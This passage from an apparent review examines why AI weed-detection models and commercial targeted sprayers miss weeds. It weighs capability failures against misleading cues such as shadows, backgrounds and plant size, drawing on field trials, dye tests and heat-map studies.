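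Weyler and colleagues also tried AugMix, which trains the network on altered and blended copies of its training images. AugMix raised the Zurich score from 0.47 to 0.77 without adding any plants from outside Bonn, so unfamiliar plants cannot explain most of the loss in Zurich. The network must have been sensitive to some aspect of the images' appearance. The alterations may have helped it recognise leaves in unfamiliar conditions, which would make the loss a capability failure, or they may have disrupted a proxy cue that worked only in Bonn. In Stuttgart, where a ground robot took the pictures at three times the resolution, AugMix raised the score only to 0.67. Adding images from many other fields, at several resolutions, raised it to 0.78.

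A model can fail on a new field even when the crop is the same. In *WeedsGalore* (2025), a model trained on one maize dataset marked no vegetation in drone images of another maize field, which is a clear capability failure.

Two studies compare a change of place with a change of year. In one of them, *BAWSeg*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) photographed two barley fields in Western Australia from 2020 to 2023. They kept the drone type, flight height, calibration and labelling rules the same throughout. Their model scored an mIoU of 75.6% on unseen parts of the field where it trained, 71.2% in the other field and 69.2% in another year. These losses are small, but the fields are less than two kilometres apart and ryegrass was the only labelled weed.

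The second study, *Can Synthetic Data Overcome the Generalization Limits of AI-Based Flower and Pod Detection* (2026), concerns cowpea flowers, not weeds, but it also tests the effect of a new plant variety. The detector's mAP50 was 76.3% in familiar conditions, 74.6% on new varieties, about 65% in another year and 52% to 67% at another location. If weed detectors behave similarly, they should lose less accuracy on a new crop variety than at a new site.

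### New years, countries and cameras

*Mitigating Domain Drift in Multi Species Segmentation with DINOv2* (Picon, Eguskiza and colleagues, 2025) tested models trained on ground-level photographs taken in Germany and Spain between 2018 and 2020. The test set had 105 phone and camera images from 2023, some from the United States, and 201 drone images taken from 6 metres up in late 2023 and 2024. The models had to identify the species at each pixel, which is harder than separating crop from weed.

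Picon and colleagues compared two types of model. One used DeepLabV3, a convolutional network. The other used DINOv2, a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant parts of an image to each other directly. DINOv2 had already learned from a large, varied set of unlabeled photographs, a process called *self-supervised* training. The researchers left DINOv2 unchanged and trained only the layers that turn its features into plant names.

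Their main measure was the *F1 score*, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score combines precision and recall, so a precision of 90% and a recall of 81% give an F1 of 0.85. On test images from the original collection, the DINOv2 model had a species F1 of 0.87 and the convolutional model 0.53. These scores fell to 0.77 and 0.24 on the 2023 images, and to 0.44 and 0.14 on the drone images. On the 2023 images, the DINOv2 model scored 0.81 in Spain, 0.61 in Germany and 0.43 in the United States, which had supplied no training images. Each country score is based on only about 35 images, and the American score has a margin of error of ±0.14.

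The DINOv2 model could still place plants in broad groups when it got the species wrong. To score a group, the researchers added up the probabilities of the species in it. For example, if the model gives probabilities of 0.30 and 0.25 to two pigweed species and 0.40 to a grass species, the grass is the most likely species, but the pigweed family, with a total of 0.55, is more likely than the grass family.

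| What the DINOv2 model had to name | Original collection | 2023 images | Drone images | Drone images, leaving out soil and dead plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Family | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Broadleaf or grass | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.99 |

Picon and colleagues conclude that most errors on the drone images came from confusing vegetation with soil or dead plants. Their figures support this well for the broad groups, since the model separates grasses from broadleaf plants almost perfectly once soil and dead plants are left out. But leaving them out raises the species score only from 0.44 to 0.53, so the model must also have confused many species with each other, often within the same family.

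Mistaking a leaf for soil is a capability failure, because the model has failed to detect the plant. Confusing closely related plants from 6 metres up is probably one too, because overhead images show less detail. Prabhakar and colleagues describe the resemblance between crops and weeds from above as a persistent problem for drones.

The convolutional model's errors on the 2023 images are harder to interpret. It still separated vegetation from background, with an F1 of 0.95 compared with 0.97 on the original collection, but its species score fell by more than half. Its features may have been too poor to identify species in new conditions. Some of the training images came from plots where people had removed every species but one, so the model may also have learned to use a plot's soil or light as a proxy for the species. Picon and colleagues did not test whether it used such a proxy.

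The species average also makes the drone result look worse than it would be for many weeding robots. It gives each category equal weight, however rare, and includes a millet that scored 0 because it was not among the training species. The DINOv2 model did much better on the crops, scoring 0.92 for soybean, 0.93 for sunflower and 0.84 for maize. It found 75% of the redroot pigweed, but only about 10% of what it labelled redroot pigweed was correct. A robot that treats every plant except the crop could tolerate that mistake as long as the other plants were also weeds. Maize would be more of a problem, because the model mislabelled about a quarter of the maize area. The robot would treat any maize labelled as a weed, though it would leave maize labelled as soil alone.

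### Growth stages

*WeedNet* (Shen, Ayanlade and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier trained on about 14 million photographs from iNaturalist, a website where volunteers share pictures of wild species. The classifier identifies 1,593 weed species with 91% accuracy overall. On nine outside collections of farm images, its accuracy without further training ranged from 26% to 72%.

Shen and colleagues studied growth stages using CWD30, an outside collection of images taken as plants develop. They tested the original model and then a version tuned on images from the collection.

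| | Early stage | Middle stage | Late stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.1% | 54.1% | 50.0% |
| After tuning | 88.8% | 94.3% | 85.0% |

The researchers attribute the low early score to seedlings' lack of distinguishing features, as they have only their seed leaves and a few true leaves. This would be a capability failure, and a severe one if the photographs did not contain enough information to identify the species. But the tuned model identified 88.8% of the early-stage plants, more than it did at the late stage, so the photographs did contain enough information. The original model either could not extract it or did not use it properly.

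The original model also did badly on mature plants, which have plenty of distinguishing features. Its accuracy was 20 points lower at the early stage than at the middle stage, while tuning added at least 35 points at every stage. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from the unfamiliar collection rather than the plants' age. Tuning may also have made the task easier. If the tuned model chose only among the species in CWD30 instead of among 1,593, its accuracy would have risen even with the same features.

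Shen and colleagues photographed weeds in Iowa from a drone and a ground vehicle between August and September 2024. Through the season, the model's accuracy stayed steady on images of individual plants but fell on wider views containing several species, because the leaves overlapped and shaded one another. Older weeds are easier to identify when they stand alone but more likely to be partly hidden, so the best time to photograph them depends on how crowded the field is.

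### Dock plants, dandelions and a car

In *Towards Robust Deep Learning-based Rumex Obtusifolius Detection from Drone Images*, Schrag, Turkoglu and colleagues (2026) trained models to detect broad-leaved dock, a large-leaved perennial weed that spreads through meadows and makes poor feed for livestock. They used photographs taken by a ground robot on Danish dairy farms for training and drone images of Swiss meadows for testing. They cut the drone images into squares about half a metre wide, and the models had to decide whether each square contained dock. The two sets had a similar resolution of about a millimetre per pixel, so a loss of fine detail is unlikely to explain the results.

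ResNets, a standard family of convolutional networks, had a median F1 of only 0.15 to 0.2 across the Swiss flights. Training more of their layers on the Danish images improved their scores on other Danish images but not on the Swiss ones. Schrag and colleagues then used unlabelled Swiss images to make the statistics of the network's features more similar between the two countries, which raised the score to as much as 0.45. The best model, a large self-supervised transformer called DINOv3 that was lightly tuned on the Danish images, reached 0.81 without any Swiss images in training.

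Even this model did badly on a few flights. On one, the light was very bright and the docks were at an early growth stage. The model found 44% of the squares with dock, and 6% of the squares it marked contained dock. People struggled with the same images, marking three times as many plants "unclear" as they confirmed to be dock. This looks like a capability failure caused by the images, and better training might not fix it.

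On other flights, the model found all the dock but also marked large-leaved dandelions, which were rare in the Danish photographs. Dandelions and docks look alike from above, so the model may have been unable to separate them. It may instead have learned to detect any large leaf, which would have reliably indicated dock in Denmark. Docks were also scarce on some flights, which by itself lowers precision.

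In the strangest error, most of the models marked a car parked by a meadow at least partly as dock. Schrag and colleagues found the same error when they left the DINO features unchanged and trained only the final classifier. Such features should easily separate a car from a plant, and the researchers suggest that the classifier never learned to do so because the Danish images contained no cars. If they are right, the features contained the necessary information but the classifier did not use it. One possible rule, "mark anything that does not look like grass", would account for the docks, the dandelions and the car. If the rule also predicted the model's other decisions, this would be a case of goal misgeneralization, but nobody has tested whether it does. Researchers could start by checking whether the model also marks stones, molehills and fence posts.

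### What better features can fix

In both the herbicide trials and the Swiss meadows, models with self-supervised features did much better than convolutional ones. The convolutional models may have had a capability failure that the better features fixed. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) offers some support for this explanation. It found that *pretraining*, in which a model learns from a large general set of images before training on its own task, helps when the new images contain something unfamiliar, but not when the failure comes from a misleading pattern in the training data.

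In one of their experiments, they added a colour tint that went with the right answer in training but not in the test. Pretrained models did hardly any better on this test than other models with the same accuracy on the original images. In another experiment, the tint appeared only in the test images, and pretrained models did clearly better. By this rule, the large gains from DINO features suggest that the main problem in the meadows and herbicide trials was unfamiliar conditions.

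The rule assumes, however, that the training data contain some examples where the misleading cue and the right answer disagree. A source field may contain none. Cohen-Wang and colleagues prove a result for a simple linear classifier that covers this case:

final weights = weights set by the training data + the part of the starting weights that the training data cannot change

Suppose a classifier adds up two weighted cues, plant size and leaf shape. Each cue counts as +1 if it looks like the crop and −1 if it looks like a weed, and a positive total means "crop". In the source field the two cues always agree, though both are occasionally wrong, so training can fix only the sum of their weights, say at 4. If pretraining starts the classifier with more weight on leaf shape, it might end with 1 for size and 3 for shape, whereas starting with more weight on size might lead to 3 and 1. For any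 given plant in the source field, both versions produce the same total, either +4 or −4.

The two classifiers disagree on a weed as large as the crop. Its size counts as +1 and its shape as −1, so the first classifier scores it 1 − 3 = −2 and correctly classifies it as a weed. The second scores it 3 − 1 = +2 and classifies it as a crop plant. They differ only in what they learned before training on the source field.

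Real networks are far more complicated, but the example shows how pretraining could prevent goal misgeneralization as well as a capability failure. We therefore cannot tell from DINOv3's success in Switzerland why the ResNets failed. They may have been unable to recognise dock from the air, or they may have been following something else that happened to coincide with dock on the Danish farms.

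## Why do commercial sprayers miss weeds?

Tests on photograph collections evaluate only the image model. On a working sprayer, the operator also chooses a threshold and the nozzles have to hit what the model finds, so a weed can escape for three reasons. The model may not have detected the weed, the weed's score may have fallen below the threshold, or the spray may have missed a weed the machine had decided to treat. Most field trials record only which weeds stayed dry or survived.

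### A dye test of See & Spray

In 2022, Tristen Avent of the University of Arkansas and eleven colleagues ran 11 field experiments on John Deere's See & Spray technology, in corn, cotton and soybean across five US states. They describe the work in *Commercial sprayer efficiency for application success on targeted weeds*. Before spraying, they put numbered stakes beside weeds and recorded each plant's species, height, width and position relative to the crop row. The spray contained a blue dye. As soon as the sprayer passed, they checked every staked weed and counted it as successfully treated if it had any dye on it.

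They staked 7,971 weeds and analysed 7,164. They left out species that the sprayer never or hardly ever missed, and all weeds larger than 25.4 centimetres, because it missed none of those. The sprayer's reported success rates are therefore a little lower than they would be for all the weeds in the fields.

The targeted plots used the lowest, medium and highest sensitivity settings, which in 2022 meant thresholds of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. In other plots the sprayer covered the whole area, which the researchers entered as a threshold of 0. They then fitted a *logistic regression*, a formula that estimates the probability p of treatment from several factors at once:

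ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ · threshold + β₂ · width + β₃ · height + β₄ · density + position + crop + weed group

The left side is the logarithm of the *odds*, the probability that the sprayer treats a weed divided by the probability that it does not. Each numbered β after the first is how much that logarithm changes when its factor rises by one unit. The last three terms add a fixed amount for each category, such as "in the row" or "grass".

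The threshold had by far the strongest effect, followed by the weed group and the plant's width. Height and position mattered less, and neither the crop nor the density of weeds made a significant difference. The table shows the estimated share of weeds treated at each group's median plant size.

| Weed group | Median height × width | Whole area sprayed | Highest sensitivity | Lowest sensitivity |
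|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morningglories (bindweed family) | 3.8 × 5.1 cm | 99.6% | 98% | 84.4% |
| Grasses | 3.2 × 5.1 cm | 99.1% | 95% | 70.3% |
| Low-growing broadleaf weeds | 1.3 × 1.3 cm | 99.1% | 95% | 68.8% |
| Mallow family | 1.3 × 1.5 cm | 98.9% | 94% | 62.9% |
| Yellow nutsedge | 7.6 × 8.3 cm | 98.5% | 92% | 55.8% |
| Pigweeds | 1.9 × 2.5 cm | 98.0% | 89% | 48.3% |

The paper presents the highest and lowest figures, such as 98.0% and 48.3% for pigweeds, as the range across the sensitivity settings, but the highest figure seems to belong to whole-area spraying. The odds at 98.0% are about 52 times the odds at 48.3%, which matches the published effect of going from whole-area spraying to the lowest setting. The paper also gives only 91.1% for slightly larger pigweeds at the highest setting. The "highest sensitivity" column is calculated from that same published effect.

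The groups differ in size, so the table does not rank them by difficulty. After adjusting for group size, yellow nutsedge was the hardest to treat. The researchers suggest this is because its thin, upright leaves are hard to detect with a camera pointing down.

### How many escapes come from the setting

The estimated success rate for a pigweed 2.5 centimetres tall and wide, growing between soybean rows, was 91.1% at the highest setting, 73.3% at medium and 53.2% at the lowest. About 9 of 100 such plants would escape at the highest setting and 47 at the lowest. The image model is the same at both settings, so the setting accounts for 38 of those 47 escapes. Of the other 9, about 2 would get no spray even if the sprayer covered the whole area, and the model scored the remaining 7 or so below 0.4 or the targeted nozzles missed them.

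This breakdown is rough because the researchers did not measure detection separately. See & Spray opens every nozzle whose droplets could reach a detected weed, so it also sprays nearby weeds that the model did not detect. The researchers believe this raised the success rates. It could also explain why success rates were no lower in crowded plots, where leaves overlap more, than in sparse ones.

Strip trials in Pennsylvania soybean fields had similar results. John Wallace of Penn State University compared whole-area spraying with targeted spraying at the lowest sensitivity, as Temple reports in *Targeted-Spray Technology Tradeoffs and Patterns* (2026). Whole-area spraying reached 97% of the weeds, and targeted spraying reached 83%. The image model cannot explain the 3% that whole-area spraying missed, because whole-area spraying doesn't depend on it. The other 14 percentage points could come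 from the model, the threshold or the aim, and testing a second sensitivity setting would have helped to separate these causes.

The lowest setting suits an operator who wants to spray only large weeds, for instance because a second herbicide, sprayed everywhere, will control the small ones. Using the lowest setting alone against pigweed seedlings is closer to a specification error. In a three-year trial reported in *Weed population impacts using targeted herbicide applications with See and Spray* (2025), using it alone let the store of weed seeds in the soil grow unacceptably.

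### Reading a curve of success against plant size

*Optimizing John Deere See & Spray*, a 2025 guide for farmers by Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues, plots a weed's chance of treatment against its height for each sensitivity setting. A pigweed 3 inches (7.6 centimetres) tall has a 70% chance of treatment at the lowest setting, 82% at medium and 95% at the highest.

The graphs also mark the largest weed that each herbicide's label allows, so a farmer can look for a size that is big enough to detect and small enough to kill. Weeds can outgrow that range quickly. A young Palmer amaranth can grow 29 centimetres in a week, and glufosinate, a common herbicide in these crops, controls weeds poorly once they pass about 8 centimetres.

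In the regression, each extra centimetre of width multiplies the odds of treatment by 1.15, and each extra centimetre of height multiplies them by 1.07. For a pigweed with a 73% chance of treatment, one more centimetre of width raises that chance to about 76%.

A limit on detection would produce this kind of curve. A smaller plant covers fewer pixels, so the model has less information and tends to give it a lower score. Plants of the same height also differ in leaf spread and shading, which would make the decline gradual. But the smoothness of the published curves is weak evidence of such a limit, because a logistic regression with these terms can only produce a smooth line that keeps rising or keeps falling, and could not have shown a sudden drop at a particular size.

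A model that had learned "large plants are weeds" would produce a similar curve. It would treat the large weeds and leave the small ones, even if its cameras showed every leaf of them. Two kinds of conflict case would separate the explanations:

- Large crop plants. A model with a detection limit should recognise them easily and spare them, while a model that took large plants for weeds would spray them.
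- Small weeds that are clearly visible, for example because the camera is closer to the ground. If the trouble is a lack of pixels, the extra detail should bring the success rate up. If the model judges plants by their real size, it should still leave them.

In the dye test, the researchers staked only weeds, so their data do not show how often the sprayer treated crop plants. They also did not vary the camera's distance.

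There is indirect evidence against the simplest form of the rule, which treats every large plant as a weed. Wallace's soybeans had four or five sets of leaves, and most stood among smaller weeds. Under this rule the machine would have sprayed along the soybean rows, but it sprayed only about 10% of the area. It is harder to rule out a milder version in which size is one of several cues and counts for too much. Size can be a legitimate cue, and Ecorobotix lists it among the features its crop models use, along with leaf shape, texture, position and colour.

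The dye test does count against the reverse rule, "small plants are weeds", which would have made the sprayer miss the largest weeds. Averaged over the other factors, the sprayer treated 94.9% of weeds in the crop row and 96.1% of those between rows. A model that relied heavily on row position should have shown a much bigger gap, though spray aimed at neighbouring weeds may have hidden part of the difference.

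Drone images support the idea that detection depends on how many pixels a weed covers. *Resource-Constrained UAV-Based Weed Detection for Site-Specific Management on Edge Devices* (2026) found that detectors did poorly on waterhemp, a pigweed that often covered only a few tens of pixels, even though the training set had plenty of it. A much rarer weed class got the highest score. But one detector beat another by about 9% on waterhemp, so the images held information that the weaker model did not use, and the model may be part of the problem even when plants are tiny.

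### Finding the cause of a single escape

On See & Spray machines, an operator can check what the model makes of a plant from the cab. Koenig Equipment's *John Deere See & Spray*, a dealer's setup guide, describes a camera view that colours detected targets blue and recognised crop green, and leaves everything else uncoloured. The guide suggests switching between low and high sensitivity to see how many more small weeds turn blue. Combined with dye on the plants, this view would separate the causes:

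| What people find at the missed weed | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| No colour, even at the highest sensitivity | The model did not detect it |
| Green, even at the highest sensitivity | The model took it for a crop plant |
| Blue at a high setting but not at the one in use | The threshold rejected it |
| Blue at the setting in use, but no dye on the plant | The spray missed it |

The first two rows are both model errors, but they suggest different causes. A weed too small to make out should usually stay uncoloured. A large, well-lit weed that turns green is more likely to reflect a wrong cue, since the model has detected the plant but misclassified it.

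The camera view is only live, so someone has to compare it with the plants on the ground. The record kept after spraying contains less. *Desboration Acres See and Spray Map June 18 2025* (Sprayers101, 2026), a See & Spray report from Ontario, gives the area covered (126.2 acres), the share sprayed (25.8%) and the rates, with a map. A map like this can show that the machine left a spot unsprayed, but not whether the model failed to detect a weed there or scored it below the threshold. Distinguishing the two would require the machine to save its images and scores so that someone could apply a different threshold to them later.

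Aiming errors need to be measured separately from detection errors. *Design of a six wheel suspension and a three-axis linear actuation mechanism* (2025) does this for a laser weeding robot. It first compares the robot's detections with a manual count, and reports that the robot detected 167 of 193 weeds. It then uses a second camera to measure the distance between each detected weed and the laser spot, and counts hits only among detected weeds, so a weed the robot failed to detect isn't counted as an aiming error.

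The available evidence suggests that aim is the smaller problem for sprayers. Avent and colleagues found no sign that speed affects See & Spray's ability to hit weeds within its working range. Montana State University's *Targeted Herbicide Applications in Montana Fallow Fields* found that droplets covered a similar share of the weeds' surface under spot spraying and whole-area spraying, about 19% to 23%. But fallow fields have no crop to block the spray.

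Treated weeds can also be misleading. Many of these machines have a *fallback mode* that sprays everything when something goes wrong. *Opportunity Costs to Consider when Adopting See & Spray Technology*, by Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues, lists driving too fast and carrying the boom too low among the triggers on See & Spray. In this mode, the machine treats weeds that its model has not detected, and anyone checking for dye would record a success.

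### A second machine in maize and soybean

ONE SMART SPRAY, from a joint venture of Bosch and BASF, uses AI to find the bands where the crop rows run, then sprays green vegetation between them, according to *Evaluating ONE SMART SPRAY for weed control* (Barnhart, Proctor and colleagues, 2025). It could not yet tell weed species apart. A Weed Science Society of America press release, *Smart Sprayer Study Confirms AI's Cost-Cutting Capabilities* (2026), says it also sprays weeds in the rows, but the paper mentions only those between them. If the paper is right, the designers chose position relative to the row as a cue, so a weed missed because it stands among the crop plants is not evidence of goal misgeneralization.

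Barnhart and colleagues tested four herbicide programmes near Manhattan, Kansas, in 2022 and 2023 and near Seymour, Illinois, in 2023. They applied each programme in four ways, either spraying the whole area or using one of three sensitivity settings, called Efficacy, Balanced and Savings, from most to least sensitive. They repeated each combination in five plots. Forty-two days after spraying the growing crop, they estimated by eye how much of the ground between the two middle rows weeds covered.

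The setting affected weed cover in some fields but not in others. In Manhattan soybean in 2023, weeds covered 1.8% of the ground after whole-area spraying, 3.4% with Efficacy, 5.5% with Balanced and 4.4% with Savings. The difference between whole-area spraying and Efficacy was not significant. In Manhattan maize that year, the setting had no significant effect, but the herbicide programme did. Weeds covered 15.1% of the ground in plots that got only spot spraying, compared with 5.5% in plots that also got two whole-area doses of a *residual* herbicide, which stays in the soil and stops new weeds from emerging. At Seymour, neither the setting nor the programme had a significant effect.

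These results are weaker evidence about missed weeds than the dye test. The estimates don't separate weeds that the machine missed from weeds that emerged after spraying, and at Seymour much of the rain fell after spraying and brought up new weeds. The estimates also leave out the crop rows, where a machine that sprays between rows would probably leave the most weeds.

The machine logged whether each nozzle was on or off at about ten points per square metre, with GPS positions. If someone had staked weeds as Avent's team did, this log could have separated the weeds that triggered a nozzle from those that did not. Barnhart and colleagues instead used it to calculate costs, did not check it against ground measurements, and lost the 2022 data to a decoding fault. Herbicide costs at the three settings never differed significantly, which suggests that the settings changed the sprayed area only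 modestly. In the taller Manhattan maize, leaves hid so much of the ground that the machine defaulted to spraying everything.

### What the manufacturers do not publish

The companies whose machines were tested helped fund and carry out both trials. Three of the dye test's twelve authors work for Blue River Technology, the John Deere subsidiary behind See & Spray. Blue River and John Deere paid for the research and supplied the sprayer. In the ONE SMART SPRAY trial, one author worked for BASF and ran the Illinois experiments, and BASF and two growers' organisations contributed funding. The university researchers still reported unflattering results in both trials, including the 48.3% for pigweeds.

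A bigger obstacle to diagnosis is missing information about the settings. See & Spray's display shows a scale from lowest to highest but not the thresholds behind it, which John Deere can change from year to year. The dye test paper, co-written by company employees, calls for more transparency about these thresholds and suggests letting the operator enter a weed size and having the machine pick a threshold that treats more than 90% of weeds that size. ONE SMART SPRAY's thresholds are also proprietary. Without these values, a farmer who sees more escapes after a software update cannot tell whether the model has changed or only the threshold.

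John Deere has been more open about how much its machines spray. It gave the University of Arkansas results from about 16,000 fields, where See & Spray treated 45% to 47% of the area on average, depending on the crop. These figures don't measure how many weeds it missed. For that, John Deere advertises a hit rate "comparable to traditional broadcast spraying". It reported that in its own 2021 trial in Illinois soybean, See & Spray controlled 84% of weeds and whole-area spraying controlled 77%. But the See & Spray plots, unlike the comparison plots, also received glufosinate over their whole area. Glufosinate kills weeds through their leaves, so it could have killed plants that the cameras never detected.

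## Do plant classifiers learn the wrong cue?

Field trials of commercial sprayers count escaped weeds but do not show which cue the image model relied on. Researchers who train their own classifiers can examine this more directly, and some have found signs that the classifiers respond to shadows or backgrounds as well as to the plants. Most of this evidence is only suggestive for weeds. It is stronger for plant disease, where researchers have removed or altered the suspected cue and measured the effect.

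### Shadows in sugarcane

Guinea grass is a tall tropical grass that invades sugarcane and is hard to tell from the crop. Saleh, Hatano and Rahimi Azghadi (2026), in *Weed Detection in Challenging Field Conditions*, trained a ResNet-50 network to find it in about 975 labelled photographs. They cut each photograph into quarters, and the network decided whether each quarter contained Guinea grass. The network reached an F1 score of 0.88 to 0.89 on the test images.

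Heat maps of the classifier's decisions, made to find the source of the remaining errors, often highlighted hard-edged shadows instead of the weed's leaves. Saleh and colleagues, who first reported this in a 2025 preprint, call it *shadow bias*: the model uses shadow edges as a proxy for vegetation.

The network may have learned this because Guinea grass was more common in the shadowy photographs. It made up 7% of the labelled plants in the 620 images taken mostly in midday sun, and 36% in the other 355, which were darker and had strong shadows. The link was weaker when counted per photograph, with 0.57 labelled patches of Guinea grass in each sunny image and 0.79 in each shadowy one. The researchers also removed some images that contained only sugarcane from the training set. Shadow was therefore a poor guide to the weed, and sugarcane casts shadows too. If the heat maps are right, shadows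 were probably one cue among several, because a classifier that used only shadows could hardly have reached an F1 of 0.89.

### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

The heat maps came from Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping, or *Grad-CAM*. The last convolutional layer of a network produces a stack of small grids called *feature maps*. Each has high values where the image contains a certain pattern, such as a leaf blade or a dark edge. Grad-CAM combines these grids in five steps:

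1. The network processes the image and produces a score y for one class, such as "Guinea grass".
2. For every cell of every feature map, the software calculates the *gradient*, which is how much y would rise if the value in that cell rose slightly.
3. It averages the gradients across each map k to get a single weight, α_k.
4. It multiplies each map A_k by its weight, adds up the results and sets negative values to zero.
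5. It enlarges the resulting grid to the size of the photograph and displays it in colour.

The fourth step can be written as:

heat = max(0, Σ_k α_k · A_k)

Suppose one map responds to leaf blades, with a value of 3 on the weed and 0 on its shadow. Another responds to dark edges, with a value of 1 on the weed and 4 on the shadow. If the leaf-blade map has a weight of 1 and the dark-edge map a weight of 2, the heat is 3 + 2 = 5 on the weed and 0 + 8 = 8 on the shadow. The shadow is brighter because the weed score is more sensitive to the dark-edge map.

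### What a heat map leaves open

A map like this suggests a cue but does not prove that the decision depends on it. One problem, which *A Dataset-Centric Benchmark of Deep Learning Methods for Grape Leaf Disease Classification* (2026) points out, is that Grad-CAM enlarges its maps from a much coarser grid. A ResNet-50 reduces an image 224 pixels wide to a 7-by-7 grid, and one cell can easily contain both a leaf and the shadow beside it.

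The averaging in the third step can also mislead, according to *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020). Suppose a feature map has a value of 1 on the leaf and 4 on the shadow. Raising the leaf value by one would add 3 to the weed score, and raising the shadow value by one would subtract 1. The average gradient is +1, so Grad-CAM gives the leaf a heat of 1 and the shadow a heat of 4. The shadow looks like the best evidence for a weed, although it lowered the score. This error does not arise in a standard ResNet-50, which averages each feature map before its final layer and so has the same gradient in every cell. It can arise in networks whose final layers are arranged differently.

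In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built a network that could not use the lower part of the image. CAM-based heat maps still gave positive scores to that part.

Heat maps can also miss a cue completely. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers added an artificial patch to training photographs of sheep, and the network learned to recognise sheep by the patch. When the network later misclassified a sheep without a patch, a heat map of that photograph could not reveal why, because there was no patch to highlight. Similarly, if a weed classifier missed Guinea grass at noon because the plant cast no shadow, its heat map could not show the missing shadow.

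Saleh and colleagues' maps may still be accurate. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) notes that an accurate map will fall outside the target object if the classifier really does use the surroundings. But a person cannot tell an accurate map from a misleading one by looking at it. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) calls an explanation *faithful* if it identifies all the regions that substantially influence the output and no others, and reports that visual inspection is not enough to establish this. A common check is to cover the highlighted regions and see whether the classifier's score falls. Saleh and colleagues did not report such a check, or a test in which they added or removed shadows.

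### What the remedy changed

Saleh and colleagues tried to reduce the bias with *pseudo-labelling*, in which a "teacher" model labels new photographs and a "student" model trains on them along with the original labelled ones. They used about 10,000 unlabelled photographs, hoping to expose the student to more varied conditions. Pseudo-labelling raised the classifier's F1 from 0.89 to 0.90.

They also switched from classifying quarters to detecting individual plants, and compared a detector called YOLOv12-s with and without pseudo-labels:

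| | Without pseudo-labels | With pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.771 | 0.782 |
| Precision | 0.804 | 0.814 |
| mAP50 | 0.807 | 0.828 |
| mAP50:95 | 0.543 | 0.529 |

Recall rose by 1.1 percentage points according to the paper's results table, or about one more plant found in every 100, although the discussion section gives the gain as about 3%. The strictest measure, mAP50:95, fell slightly. Without repeated training runs or significance tests, differences this small could be chance.

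Even a larger gain would not have shown that the detector relied less on shadows. The heat maps came from the classifier, and the researchers did not test the detector for the same bias before or after the remedy. Pseudo-labelling could also have preserved the problem, since the student model would have been trained on any shadows that the teacher model had labelled as weeds.

### Classifying weeds without the weed

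Another way to look for a misleading cue is to remove most of the plant from the test images and see how well the classifier still does. Dalal, Okonoda and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification*, trained four convolutional networks on each of eight plant collections. They tested the networks on patches of 20 by 20 pixels, cut from the corners and centre of each test image and enlarged to normal size. A network that relied on the plant should do little better than chance on a patch of soil.

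Three of the collections concerned weeds. The percentages are averages over the four networks.

| Collection | Classes | Whole images | Patches | Chance | Patches, with equal class sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeedCrop | 2 | 92.2% | 91.1% | 50% | Two networks above chance, two at chance |
| DeepWeeds | 9 | 68.1% | 51.7% | 11.1% | About chance |
| OpenSprayer | 2 | 93.4% | 70.2% | 50% | All four networks above chance |

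The last column matters because some classes have many more images than others. If 90% of a collection's images showed weeds, a network that labeled every patch "weed" would score 90% without using the patches. When Dalal and colleagues tested equal numbers of images from each class, the apparent skill on DeepWeeds disappeared. OpenSprayer was the only collection on which all four networks stayed clearly above chance.

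The OpenSprayer patches must therefore contain some information about the correct label. It could come from the soil, the light or the surrounding vegetation, or from the weed itself, because a large plant can extend into the centre or a corner of the image. The test does not show that a network uses the background when the whole plant is visible. A classifier might rely on leaf shape in ordinary images and use soil colour only when there is no leaf.

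In a follow-up study, *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026) tried to identify the visual properties involved. They matched individual neurons in the networks with measurable properties of the patches, such as edges and texture, and confirmed 27% of the matches on new images. The rate was lowest (19%) for a cassava collection that had shown strong background effects and highest (41%) for a sugarcane collection that had shown moderate ones. Finding neurons that respond to background texture therefore did not indicate how well a network could classify from the background.

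### Position in the crop row

A cue outside the plant can be useful. Farmers sow many crops in evenly spaced rows, while weeds come up more or less at random, so a plant's position helps identify it. Lottes, Behley and colleagues at the University of Bonn deliberately built this cue into a network for sugar beet in *Fully Convolutional Networks with Sequential Information for Robust Crop and Weed Detection* (2018). They gave the network five images at a time, covering a strip of the row, so that it could learn the planting pattern as well as the look of the plants. For comparison, they trained a similar network that handled each image separately.

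| Test | F1 with image sequences | F1 with single images |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in Bonn in 2016, tested in Stuttgart | 92.4% | 81.9% |
| Trained in Bonn in 2016, tested in Bonn in 2017 | 86.6% | 73.7% |
| Trained on young beets, tested about 10 days later | 92.3% | 69.3% |
| Simulated plants with no distinguishing features | 93.6% | 47.3% |

For the simulation, Lottes and colleagues replaced every plant with a plain blob. All the blobs in a sequence were the same size, so only their arrangement could distinguish crops from weeds. They also placed some weeds in the crop rows and labelled them as weeds. Treating everything in the row as crop would have misclassified these weeds, so a network had to learn the spacing between crop plants to identify them. The network given image sequences found 84.2% of the in-row weeds, compared with 9.4% for the network given single images.

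Developers can learn little about a model's cues from the usual accuracy test. Lottes and colleagues tested four versions of their network, from a basic one to the full design. All four scored between 96.5% and 97.5% on unseen images from the Bonn 2016 field, but their scores in Stuttgart ranged from 69.3% to 92.4%. A developer with only the Bonn images would have had almost no reason to prefer the version that did best in Stuttgart.

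The growth-stage test also produced a possible case of a wrong cue, though in the single-image network. That network was trained on beets with leaves of about 1 square centimetre and tested on beets about six times larger. It still found 94% of the beets but only 46% of the weeds, and 29% of what it labelled as beet was something else. It may have been unable to recognise the older weeds, or it may have learned that larger plants were beets, which would have become misleading once the weeds had grown. A breakdown of the errors by plant size would help to distinguish these explanations, but Lottes and colleagues did not report one.

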